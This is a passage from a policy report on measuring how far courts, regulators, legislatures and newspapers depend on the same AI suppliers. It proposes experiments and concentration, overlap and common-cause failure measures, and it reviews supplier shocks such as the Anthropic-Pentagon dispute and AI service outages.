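### Experiments with judges and law students

Studies of human reliance on algorithms report very different rates, partly because they count different things. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, 70% of the time. But that 70% includes cases in which the judge would have made the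 same decision without the score. If judges would have made the recommended choice 65% of the time anyway, for example, the score raised agreement by only five percentage points.

Other studies in the review found that people often override AI recommendations, and do so in patterned ways. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the advice at sentencing. If staff at two institutions distrust a tool's advice about the same kinds of people, they will also trust its advice about the same remaining groups, and the errors they let through will tend to overlap.

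A risk score is a single number, whereas the tools in this report mostly read documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines work closer to theirs. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond, which happens in 94% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles. With no defendant to point out mistakes, these cases lack the safeguard that Shavell saw in appeals.

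The researchers first audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented it, and in another 10% the amount should have been lower. (The two groups may overlap.)

The court's research attorneys have about four minutes for each case, and the files average 55 pages, so independent human review is not always a strong check to begin with.

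The team then gave 66 law students similar cases. Students with an AI assistant that cited passages in the file were 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The largest gains came on requirements that took a long search through the documents. The students had more time than court staff do, and the researchers expect the tool to help busier reviewers at least as much.

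An average gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining errors overlap. Two students using the same AI assistant might each miss fewer defects than they would alone, but be more likely to miss the same ones. If several students reviewed each case, Worledge and colleagues could check this with their existing records by comparing how often pairs of aided students and pairs of unaided students missed the same defect.

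How a tool presents its output may matter as much as which model it uses. The paper cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which AI highlighting of legal complaints saved law students 30% of their time with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. It also cites research in which free-form AI explanations led people to accept more wrong advice, while links to checkable evidence led them to accept less. A court worried about shared errors might therefore gain more from a tool that directs its clerks to the supporting documents than from changing suppliers.

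Courts have mostly responded to AI errors by telling lawyers to be careful. After more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations, lawyers must independently review what AI helps them file. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that nobody can judge how much checking is enough without knowing how often AI tools fail at legal work, how serious the failures are and how easy they are to detect, and that research barely describes any of the three. Ease of detection matters most when asking whether institutions will fail together, because an error that is hard for one institution to notice is probably hard for the next.

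The evidence so far suggests only that institutions sharing a model are likely to receive many of the same wrong answers, and that buying from different developers reduces this overlap less than the number of suppliers implies. None of these studies shows how often a regulator, a court and a newspaper would all act on the same wrong answer.

### The missing experiment

To find out, researchers could give the same flawed files to agency reviewers, court clerks, legislative aides and journalists, and randomly assign the staff of each institution to one of three conditions:

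- everyone uses the same model;
- each institution uses a different model;
- nobody uses AI.

The interface should look the same for every model. Researchers should also rotate the models, so that each one serves as the shared model equally often and no institution always gets the best one. Otherwise a difference between the first two conditions could reflect a difference in the models' accuracy.

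The files should come from settled matters, as in the proposed tests of deployed tools, and should already be public. Forty could contain a flaw that all four institutions ought to catch, and another 20 could be sound, to measure false alarms. Participants should see the models' actual output, including any correct warnings.

Wrong advice also has to be about as rare in the experiment as in ordinary work, or staff will become unusually suspicious. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to an algorithm as depending partly on the experiment's design, including which cases come with advice. Researchers could test for this by giving some participants more wrong advice than others.

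The main result would be how often all four institutions miss the same flaw. Because participants work separately, researchers can calculate this by multiplying the four institutions' miss rates for each flawed file and averaging the products. Suppose staff at each institution miss half of all flaws. If every flaw is equally easy to miss, all four institutions will miss the same flaw about 6% of the time. If staff miss one half of the flaws 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the figure rises to about 33%.

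The group without AI would supply what the leaderboard studies lack, a measure of each file's difficulty that doesn't come from the models. Comparing the three conditions would also help decide between the three views of the risk:

| How often all four miss a flaw | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Much more often with one shared model than with different ones | Sharing a model causes joint failure, and using different models helps |
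| Equally often with shared and different models, and more often than without AI | Different models mislead people in the same way, so a supplier count would miss the risk |
| About equally often in all three conditions | AI makes little difference to joint failure, as sceptics expect |
| Less often with AI, even when everyone shares a model | The gain in accuracy outweighs the overlap |

If five people from each institution read each file in each condition, 60 files would require 3,600 reviews. At half an hour per review, 300 participants could each finish their share in six hours. A smaller second round could imitate sequential review by giving the court clerks the agency's written decision along with the file.

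## How to calculate concentration and overlap

Experiments with flawed files could show how much harm a shared model does. To measure how much institutions rely on the same suppliers, researchers need a table with a row for each institution and a column for each supplier. Each cell gives the share of the institution's AI use that depends on that supplier.

### Building the table

Researchers would start by listing one institution's AI uses. Counting the hours that staff spend with a tool would understate dependence, because a summary that takes two minutes to produce may replace three hours of reading. A better measure is how many extra hours the work would take without AI. Each use also needs a criticality weight, since an hour of case summaries matters more to a court than an hour of routine letters. This invented court gives its core uses a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1:

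| Use | Extra hours a month without AI | Weight | Weighted hours | Product | Base model | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing case files | 100 | 3 | 300 | A | Model X | Cloud 1 |
| Checking citations | 60 | 3 | 180 | B | Model Y | Cloud 2 |
| Routine letters | 240 | 1 | 240 | C | Model X | Cloud 2 |

A supplier's share is the sum of its weighted hours divided by the total of 720. The largest product has 42% of the court's AI use, the largest host 58% and the largest base model 75%. The HHI is 0.35 for products, 0.51 for hosts and 0.63 for base models, so a list of products would make the court look much more diversified than it is.

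Media researchers have found the same effect with ownership. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) reports that the four largest competitors in Poland have 70% of the market if each website domain counts separately, and 87% if domains with the same owner count together. Grouping by owner can never lower concentration, but moving from products to base models can, because a product such as CoCounsel spreads its work over several companies' models.

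For a product like that, the vendor would have to report what proportion of requests each model handled. Some tasks may need two models, for instance if one drafts and the other checks. When calculating the HHI, researchers should split the hours for those tasks between the two models, because shares have to add up to 1. But when estimating the effect of losing a supplier, they should count all the hours for each model, because losing either one would stop the task.

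The weights are a matter of judgement. The Financial Stability Board suggests sorting uses by whether they support core business lines, critical operations or low-risk internal processes, and warns that surveys alone may not be enough to assess how critical a use is. Researchers can check how much the weights affect the result. If every use at the court had the same weight, Model X's share would be 85%. If core uses had a weight of 10, its share would be 67%, so the court depends mainly on Model X in both cases.

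The pooled shares are the average of all the institutions' rows. Each institution counts equally, so that a department with 50,000 staff does not outweigh a newspaper with 50.

### One example, three arrangements

Suppose that a regulator, a court, a legislature and a newspaper, all invented, use AI in one of three ways:

1. Each uses a different supplier.
2. Each splits its use equally among the same four suppliers.
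3. All four use a single supplier.

To measure the overlap between two institutions, take the smaller of their two shares for each supplier and add these up:

overlap = min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) + … + min(aₙ, bₙ)

Here a₁ is the first institution's share for supplier 1, and b₁ is the second institution's. If a court gets 75% of its AI from Model X and 25% from Model Y, and a regulator gets 40% from X and 60% from Y, their overlap is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Four institutions make six pairs, and the mean pairwise overlap is the average of the six pairs' overlaps.

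The supplier-loss count is the number of institutions that would lose more than half of their weighted AI use if one supplier disappeared. Researchers would calculate it for every supplier and report the highest result.

| | Different suppliers | Same four suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled HHI | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean pairwise overlap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier-loss count | 1 | 0 | 4 |

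The HHI is the same in the first two arrangements. The overlap differs between those two but is the same in the second and third, although losing a supplier would take away a quarter of each institution's AI in the second and all of it in the third. The supplier-loss count differs in all three. It is 0 for the second arrangement because the cut-off is a half and each institution would lose only a quarter of its AI. With a cut-off of a fifth, the count would be 4.

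The supplier-loss count is the best of the three measures for assessing loss of service, especially at the base-model and host levels. It should also cover the loss of several suppliers at once, which could happen if they share a cloud host. If three of the four suppliers failed together, three institutions would lose all their AI in the first arrangement, and all four would lose 75% of theirs in the second. Spreading work over the same four suppliers therefore limits each institution's loss when one supplier fails, but means that every institution loses most of its AI when three fail.

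Overlap is better than concentration for measuring shared error, but researchers should calculate it separately for each task. In the second arrangement, the overall overlap is 1 whether institutions choose models at random or by task. If each institution picks one of the four models at random for every file, all four will use the same model on only one file in 64, on average. But if each always uses Model X for summaries and the other three models for other work, all four will read a summary from Model X every time.

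For shared steering, the pooled HHI is a reasonable guide to how many companies a government would have to pressure. To control all the AI that the four institutions use, the government would have to pressure four companies in the first two arrangements and one in the third.

### Carrying unknown suppliers as ranges

Real tables will have gaps, mostly because vendors don't name their base models. Suppose the same four institutions filled in the base-model table below. The court is the one from the first table, but the vendor of product B has refused to name its model.

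| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Court | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Legislature | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Newspaper | 45% | 0% | 35% | 20% |
| Average | 45% | 20% | 16% | 19% |

Researchers should calculate each figure twice, assigning the unknown use first to give the lowest possible result and then the highest. They should not drop the unknown entries and rescale the rest, because that would make the court appear 100% dependent on Model X.

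The HHI is lowest if the unknown use is spread over many small suppliers, which add almost nothing to the index, and highest if the largest known supplier accounts for all of the unknown use. In this example, the HHI is between 0.27 and 0.47.

The lower limit for the overlap between two institutions is their known overlap. The upper limit adds both institutions' unknown shares, up to a maximum of 1. The regulator and the court have a known overlap of 0.60, so their range is 0.60 to 1. The range for the legislature and the court is 0 to 0.35. Averaged over the six pairs, the range is 0.33 to 0.70. The true maximum average is somewhat lower than 0.70, because the regulator's unknown model can't match every other institution's at once.

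If Model X disappeared, the regulator and the court would certainly lose more than half of their AI use. The newspaper would too if its unknown use also runs on Model X, so the supplier-loss count is 2 or 3.

These ranges are narrow enough to be useful because only about a fifth of the use is unknown. In the US inventory, by contrast, agencies named a supplier in at most 23% of high-impact entries. If two agencies could each name suppliers for only 23% of their AI use, and none of those suppliers were the same, their overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

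### Shared hosting among government websites

Researchers already calculate similar figures for the companies that host government websites. For *Of Choices and Control* (2024), Kumar, Carisimo and colleagues collected more than a million pages and files from government sites in 61 countries and identified the network that served each one. They calculated two HHIs for each country, one by number of web addresses and one by amount of data.

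Nineteen governments relied mainly on their own or state-owned networks, and 12 of these (63%) served most of their data from a single network. Among the 25 that relied mainly on global companies, only 8 (32%) did. The global companies' customers look safer when concentration is measured within each country, but many of them share the same few suppliers, whereas different countries' state networks are separate. Cloudflare alone served 49 of the 61 governments. Governments that spread their sites over global providers may have moved towards the second arrangement in the invented example.

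A supplier's number of customers is also a poor measure of how much each one depends on it. The three governments that relied on Cloudflare most got 72%, 58% and 56% of their data through it. By the over-half test, losing Cloudflare would affect at least these three governments, but possibly far fewer than the 49 that use it.

Kumar and colleagues could do all this without asking anyone, because a public website has to reveal its network address, but they couldn't see services behind a login. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) points out that when a website uses a company such as Cloudflare for protection, outsiders can identify only that company, not the host behind it. A table of AI suppliers should list such a host as unknown rather than name the protection company in its place.

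Computer Weekly's *Data dive* used similar public records to map the suppliers of 19 UK government departments and 10 local councils. It found 2,823 connections and described the results as dominated by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Those three account for 867 connections, or 31%, while 1,894, or 67%, lead to the government's own systems. These percentages give equal weight to connections that differ in importance, such as a record that lets Google verify who owns a domain and the server that delivers a department's email.

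Computer Weekly also gave each body an "entanglement score", dividing its number of distinct supplier connections by its total connections. The Department for Transport was rated one of the least entangled, although 79% of its footprint was with Google Cloud, a share that alone implies an HHI of at least 0.62. The article acknowledges that a dispute with Google Cloud could paralyse the department, so the score is a poor guide to that risk.

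A high HHI may also reflect a market with few suppliers. Kumar's *When Consolidation is Not a Choice* compares government sites with commercial sites in the same country. In Australia, the two groups had similar concentration, which Kumar attributes to the market. In India, more than 85% of government sites relied on a state body, the National Informatics Centre. Commercial sites did not show this pattern, so she treats it as the government's choice. Researchers could compare courts with law firms in the same way. If law firms used a wide range of models and courts used one, the cause would more likely be court procurement than a lack of alternatives.

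Her results for Algeria show why each level needs its own figure. Telecom Algeria, a domestic company, hosted more than 80% of the government's sites, but all of them relied on Cloudflare to turn website names into network addresses.

### Overlapping portfolios among banks

Two banks that have never lent to each other can still fail together if they have lent to the same borrowers. Researchers who study banks therefore treat shared borrowers much as this section treats shared suppliers.

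Cellai and Fitzpatrick (2019), in *The Network Effect in Credit Concentration Risk*, point out that a bank's HHI does not measure how many borrowers it shares with other banks. They propose a Dependency Index, which is 0 for a bank that shares no borrowers and rises towards 1 as its loans overlap more with those of other banks. In a sample of two banks, the one with the more concentrated loans was slightly less exposed through shared borrowers. In a sample of four, one bank had about the same HHI as two others but a much higher Dependency Index.

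In the three invented arrangements, the Dependency Index would be 0, 0.75 and 0.75, so, like pairwise overlap, it doesn't distinguish the second from the third. But it also accounts for size, because a large lender affects a small one more than the small one affects it. This would be useful if researchers gave institutions different weights.

Roncoroni, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *Interconnected Banks and Systemically Important Exposures*, also account for how much each bank can afford to lose. For each type of borrower, such as households in one country, they divide each bank's lending by its capital. The overlap between two banks is the smaller of the two results. Two banks with identical loans therefore have a low overlap if both have plenty of capital.

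For a court or newsroom, the equivalent of capital is the time staff have to do the work by hand. Suppose two courts would each need 300 extra hours a month without Model X. The first can free up 600 hours, for instance by postponing training and less urgent cases, and the second can free up 100. Both would have the same share in the table, but only the second court would fall behind.

Roncoroni and colleagues studied data on 26 of the largest banks in the euro area and found that internationally diversified lending made the banking system more resilient to small shocks but less resilient to large ones. The second arrangement, in which everyone uses the same four suppliers, is also less resilient to large shocks, though the mechanism differs because banks also pass losses to one another through loans.

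They also checked their simple measure against a full simulation of how losses spread, and the two were highly correlated. In a similar check, *Monitoring indirect contagion* (Cont and Schaanning, 2019) found that indicators calculated from European banks' holdings tracked the losses from forced asset sales in simulated crises and gave different information from the banks' size. Nobody has tested an AI overlap index this way. Outage drills could do so by showing whether pairs of institutions with a high overlap are more likely to miss deadlines together when the auditor cuts off a supplier.

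Two offices that both use Microsoft needn't have anything special in common if nearly every office uses it. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (Gualdi, Cimini and colleagues, 2016) tests whether the overlap between two investors could be chance by comparing it with the overlap between random portfolios. The random portfolios keep, on average, the real number of different securities per investor and the real number of investors per security. Two pairs of investors can each have 50 securities in common, but only one pair may pass the test, because the other pair's overlap could easily be chance.

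For AI, this test would be good at finding hidden links, such as two agencies that copied the same contract. It would be the wrong test for outage risk, because an outage at a supplier that everyone uses would stop everyone's work, however predictable the overlap was.

A supplier table also leaves out direct links between institutions, so it misses errors that one institution passes to another in an AI summary. *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (2018) found the opposite gap in finance, where measuring only direct exposures between institutions, and ignoring their shared investments, understated total risk by up to 50%. Researchers should record AI summaries passed between institutions in a separate list.

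### The beta-factor model

None of these figures gives the probability that several checks will miss the same fault. Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate it, which they use for backup equipment. A plant may have four pumps so that it can keep running if three fail, but a flood could stop all four.

The common-cause model, also called the beta-factor model, divides each unit's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that hit every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes that hit each unit separately. For n units, the probability that all of them fail is about

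βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If four independent checks each miss a fault with probability 0.2, β is 0 and all four miss it with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. If a tenth of each check's miss probability has a common cause, β is 0.1 and all four miss it with probability 0.02 + 0.18⁴, or about 0.021, which is about 13 times as high.

Almost all of the 0.021 comes from the common cause, so adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps. With six checks, the probability is still 0.020. Halving β to 0.05 would reduce it to 0.011 with four checks. In the benefits case, where all four institutions trusted the same summary in 30% of cases, β is about 0.3.

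The calculation assumes that the common cause reaches every check, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose only the regulator and the court share an AI model, and the legislature and the newspaper work independently. With β still at 0.1, the first two both miss the fault with probability 0.02 + 0.18², or about 0.052, and all four miss it with probability 0.052 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.002. That is a tenth of the figure when all four share the model. The supplier table shows which institutions belong in the same group.

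β has to come from tests with planted errors. Suppose researchers run 500 errors through two checks that each miss 20% of them. If the checks were independent, about 20 errors would get past both. If 30 get past both instead, the formula with n = 2 gives a β of about 0.16. With that β, the probability that four such checks would all miss an error is about 3%.

The uncertainty is large even with 500 errors. Chance alone could easily change a count of 30 by 10 in either direction, so β could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30, and the probability that all four checks miss an error could be from 0.16% to about 6%.

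The expected count of 20 also assumes all the errors are equally hard to spot. If some are harder, the formula will indicate a common cause even where none exists. Jo and colleagues raised the same baseline problem about models. Researchers should therefore compare the result with the joint misses of staff who work without AI.

### The effective number of checks

Another common summary is the effective number of checks:

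n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between pairs of checks. With four checks and an r of 0.5, it is 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. With the same r, no number of checks would bring it above 2.

This formula describes the variance of an average. Suppose four institutions each estimate how many people lost their benefits, and someone averages the estimates. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is only as precise as the average of 1.6 independent estimates. The formula is useful for pooled forecasts or cost estimates, but it doesn't show how often all four institutions will miss the same fault.

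Consider two invented sets of files, in both of which each institution misses 20% of the faults and the correlation between any two institutions' misses is 0.5:

- In the first set, all four institutions rely on the same summary for half of the files and work independently on the rest. All four miss the fault in about 10% of the files.
- In the second set, the institutions always work independently, but a third of the files are hard. Each institution misses 60% of the faults in the hard files and none in the others. All four miss the fault in about 4% of the files.

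The effective number is 1.6 for both sets, although joint failure is more than twice as common in the first.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. This doesn't mean that r in the formula is 0.6, because the 60% figure leaves out every question that at least one model got right.

### Figures to publish together

A useful release could fit in one short table. This one uses the four invented institutions with unknown models, and assumes that an average pair of them had the planted-error results described above:

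| Figure | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weighted AI use with an unknown base model | 19% | – |
| Pooled HHI for base models | – | 0.27 to 0.47 |
| Mean pairwise overlap | – | 0.33 to 0.70 |
| Institutions losing over half their AI use if one model disappears | – | 2 to 3 |
| Planted errors that both institutions in an average pair miss (4% if independent) | 6% | 4% to 8% |

The release should not give a single best estimate for figures that depend on unknown suppliers, because a midpoint would suggest knowledge that nobody has. It should repeat the HHI, the overlap and the supplier-loss count for products and hosts, and state how much they change with different criticality weights. It should leave out the effective number of checks unless the institutions average their estimates.

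Comparisons with other groups should use the same index, because the choice of index can change how concentrated a group appears. When websites are counted under their ultimate owners, *Who Owns the Online Media?* finds low concentration in eight of ten countries using the HHI, but medium or high concentration in seven using the combined share of the four largest firms. The four-firm share would be useless for four institutions with one supplier each, because it would always be 100%.

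If the institutions are a random sample, such as 100 courts out of 1,000, the ranges also need to allow for chance. Kumar did this for websites with the bootstrap method. For courts, a computer would draw 100 courts from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculate the HHI. After 5,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results give the range. If some suppliers are unknown, researchers should run the bootstrap twice, once with the unknown use assigned to give the lowest HHI and once with it assigned to give the highest. They should then publish the bottom of the first range and the top of the second. The bootstrap isn't needed for the four institutions above, since all of them are in the table.

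The release doesn't have to name the model whose loss would do the most damage, or the institutions that would lose it. Each institution could confidentially receive its own row and its overlap with the rest of the group. That would be enough to show a court, for example, that it shares Model X with most of the institutions meant to catch its mistakes.

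## Whether an index would warn in time

Publishing these figures would give early warning only if at least one of them rose long enough before several checks failed together for institutions to act, and seldom rose when no failure followed. Institutions would need time for the change to appear in the published figures and then time to replace a supplier. The US inventory is annual and is published about five weeks after submission, so a change at a random point in the year becomes public about seven months later on average. If replacing the supplier took another seven months, about as long as the Pentagon planned to take to remove Claude in 2026, the figure would have to rise about 14 months before the failure.

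Nobody was publishing such an index during recent supplier shocks, but it is possible to work out roughly what one would have shown.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began in negotiations to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic agreed to all except mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company essential to national security or label it a supply chain risk.

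On 27 February, President Trump posted an order for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth posted that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for a transition period of up to six months. Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) lists a formal determination dated 3 March that did not reach the company until 19 March.

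The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases:

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: temporarily blocked the designation and the order to agencies | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

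Anthropic argues that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. The Pentagon holds that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her evidence included an internal Pentagon memo that raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

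The Washington judges applied a different law and had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse authorized national security work. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. But the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

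The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse argued that the court would probably grant the rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

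### Who lost access, and what the inventory would have shown

The Pentagon intended to finish removing Claude by 30 September, seven months after the order and about a month past Hegseth's limit, according to Outlook Business. The Department of Health and Human Services cut off access to Claude for its staff, including FDA reviewers. There seems to be no public record of which other civilian agencies lost Claude, how long they took to replace it, or which of them restored it after the California ruling in March. They may have acted differently because there were no government-wide instructions for carrying out Trump's post when Mondaq described the dispute.

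Agencies were due to publish their inventories a month before the order, so the data were about as recent as an annual list can be. The 25 entries that mentioned Claude would have identified some of the agencies at risk. But the inventory doesn't cover the Pentagon, doesn't have to name the model inside a product such as Elsa, and doesn't show how long a replacement would take.

No measure of concentration would have predicted the order, which came out of a contract negotiation. An index can estimate how much damage a shock would do, but not when the shock will come.

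The order didn't cause the kind of joint failure this report is about. It didn't bind courts, Congress or newspapers, and House staff could still use Claude in June. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic might have reached further if the courts had let it stand. A software company that sold to both the Pentagon and the courts might have had to drop Claude for all its customers.

The shock may also have increased overlap. Elsa moved to Gemini, which both chambers of Congress also allow. If other agencies moved to the same few alternatives, an index would have risen after the shock instead of before it.

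### The International Criminal Court's email

In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the email of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Trump had issued a sanctions order in February over the court's actions against the United States and Israel. Techzine reports that Microsoft denies stopping or suspending services to the court and says it stayed in contact with the court when Khan's account was disconnected (*Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*).

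heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* describes a continuing dispute over who disconnected him. The two accounts may be compatible. The court could have closed the account itself, or Microsoft could have cut off one sanctioned person while serving everyone else.

The court later decided to replace Microsoft 365 with openDesk, a European open-source suite, on about 1,800 workstations. The switch was still under way in November 2025, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* calls the switch pre-emptive, because the US was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole court.

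This case involved email and office software rather than AI, but a court official did lose a tool amid a political dispute. An index of the court's dependence on Microsoft would probably have stayed high for years, with no rise before the lockout. The high level would still have been a reason to prepare. The sanctions order was a better warning of the timing, since it came about three months before the reports of the lockout.

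### Outages that affect several services

In December 2024, an outage took down ChatGPT, OpenAI's video model Sora and the programming interface that other companies use to access OpenAI's models, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *ChatGPT faces second outage in December* (2024). The article gives 11 December as the start, but that is probably the date of the month's first outage, because the article appeared on 27 December and describes the second.

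A local fault can have worldwide effects. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI blamed a global ChatGPT outage on a database failure in one region of a cloud provider. OpenAI promised to change its systems so they could switch away from a failed region much faster.

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 outages at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. They include 709 disruptions of one to 24 hours that affected developers using the models of 17 AI companies. Among those for which the company gave a cause, 27% began with a cloud provider. But 95% of status reports omit the root cause, so outsiders usually can't tell whether two AI services failed for the same reason.

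At least one of the 17 companies had such a disruption in 2,215 of the 15,600 hours that Wu studied, or about one hour in seven. An alarm that sounded whenever any major model was down would therefore produce far too many false warnings.

### What outages reveal about dependence

Outages are useful natural experiments because users don't choose when they happen. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they studied eight outages in US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. The researchers checked news reports to make sure no other services had failed at the same times.

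The fall came about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to analyse information, not to place trades. It was larger for companies that had just released news. Chong puts the average fall at roughly 10%, but Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%. Both articles come from the university where the research was done, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

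*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024, the working-paper version) used changes in trading during outages to estimate how heavily each company's investors relied on AI. A similar calculation could estimate each newsroom's dependence on ChatGPT without a survey.

Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) used outages to test whether ChatGPT makes people act alike. The study compared 21 outages with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Share prices moved together less during outages, when one common factor explained 11.4% of the short-term variation in stock returns across the market, compared with 17.0% normally. But the data don't show which investors used ChatGPT or what answers they got.

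The two teams disagree about whether this use helps markets. Cheng and colleagues find that ChatGPT makes share prices more informative in the long run, while He finds that it leads small investors to overreact together. A change in output during an outage is evidence that people use the tool, but not that it does harm.

### An outage study for newsrooms, legislatures and courts

Researchers could record when newspapers publish articles, when legislators' offices issue press releases and when courts post orders. They would compare output during each outage with output in the same hours on the same weekday in the three previous weeks, leaving out any week that also had an outage. They would also need a comparison group of institutions that use a different supplier, because a big news story that broke during an outage could hide the outage's effect.

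A single outage would rarely be enough to detect a fall in output. If a group of newspapers normally publishes 400 articles in two hours, chance could easily move the count up or down by 20, so a 6% fall (24 articles) would prove little. Over 25 similar outages, the expected total would be 10,000, give or take about 100, and a 6% fall (600 articles) would stand out. Real output varies more than this, so the study might need more outages. Wu counted 175 OpenAI disruptions in 22 months, though some affected only developers.

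The effect of an outage may not appear on the same day. Wu found that about a third fewer people than usual released new automated trading programs both on the day of an eight-hour AI disruption and two days later, while programs already in use kept trading normally. Court orders can take weeks to write, so a two-hour outage might leave no trace in a court's records. Newsrooms with hourly deadlines are better subjects for studying outages that short.

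Longer withdrawals would reveal more about courts and regulators. Italy blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023 (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that during the ban, Italian financial analysts issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and accuracy fell. Researchers could similarly compare regulators that lost Claude in 2026 with those that relied on other models.

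If output stays steady during an outage, staff may not need AI, or they may have switched to another chatbot. Cheng thinks a single outage won't shut down financial markets, because big institutions already use several tools. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at times when several suppliers failed at once. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If newsrooms' output fell only when all three were down, their reporters were probably switching between them.

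Researchers could look for shared errors by checking which important exceptions different newspapers left out when covering the same official reports. If articles were less likely to omit the same exception during outages of the newspapers' usual AI tool, the tool might be causing the shared omission. A change in how long the articles took to write wouldn't show whether it was.

### Annual reports and fast model changes

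If a vendor replaced the base model in a product every six months, and an agency accurately reported the model once a year on the US schedule, the latest public entry would name the model in use about 16% of the time. Quarterly reports with the same publication delay would raise this to 55%, and a notice within a week of each change would raise it to 96%.

Annual reports are therefore a poor way to track shared error, because two institutions can start making the same mistakes on the day a vendor changes a model. They are better suited to tracking substitutability, which usually declines more slowly as staff write prompts, connect the tool to their files and forget older ways of working. The FDA employee who objected to losing Claude estimated the lost effort at 18 months. An estimate of switching time may still be roughly right after seven months.

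A supplier can also suddenly become harder to replace, for example if the government bans the only good alternative. But an index shouldn't assume that an institution becomes more dependent every year it uses a tool. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, probably because they had learned from it.

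### Why no alarm threshold is defensible yet

To choose a warning threshold, researchers would need to know how high the index was before past joint failures and how often it was equally high when nothing happened. There seems to be no documented case of several accountability institutions failing together because of a shared AI supplier, so researchers can't yet tell whether an HHI of 0.5 is dangerous or harmless. Competition authorities' cut-offs wouldn't help, because they are meant for assessing mergers and market power.

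Even a good alarm would often be wrong if joint failures are rare. Suppose they happen in one calendar quarter in 50. An alarm that comes before 80% of them, but also goes off in 10% of the other quarters, would be right only about one time in seven. Institutions that switched supplier after every alarm would usually be switching when no joint failure was coming.

If researchers saw no joint failure in five years, that wouldn't prove the risk is small. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14% per quarter, or about one failure every seven quarters.

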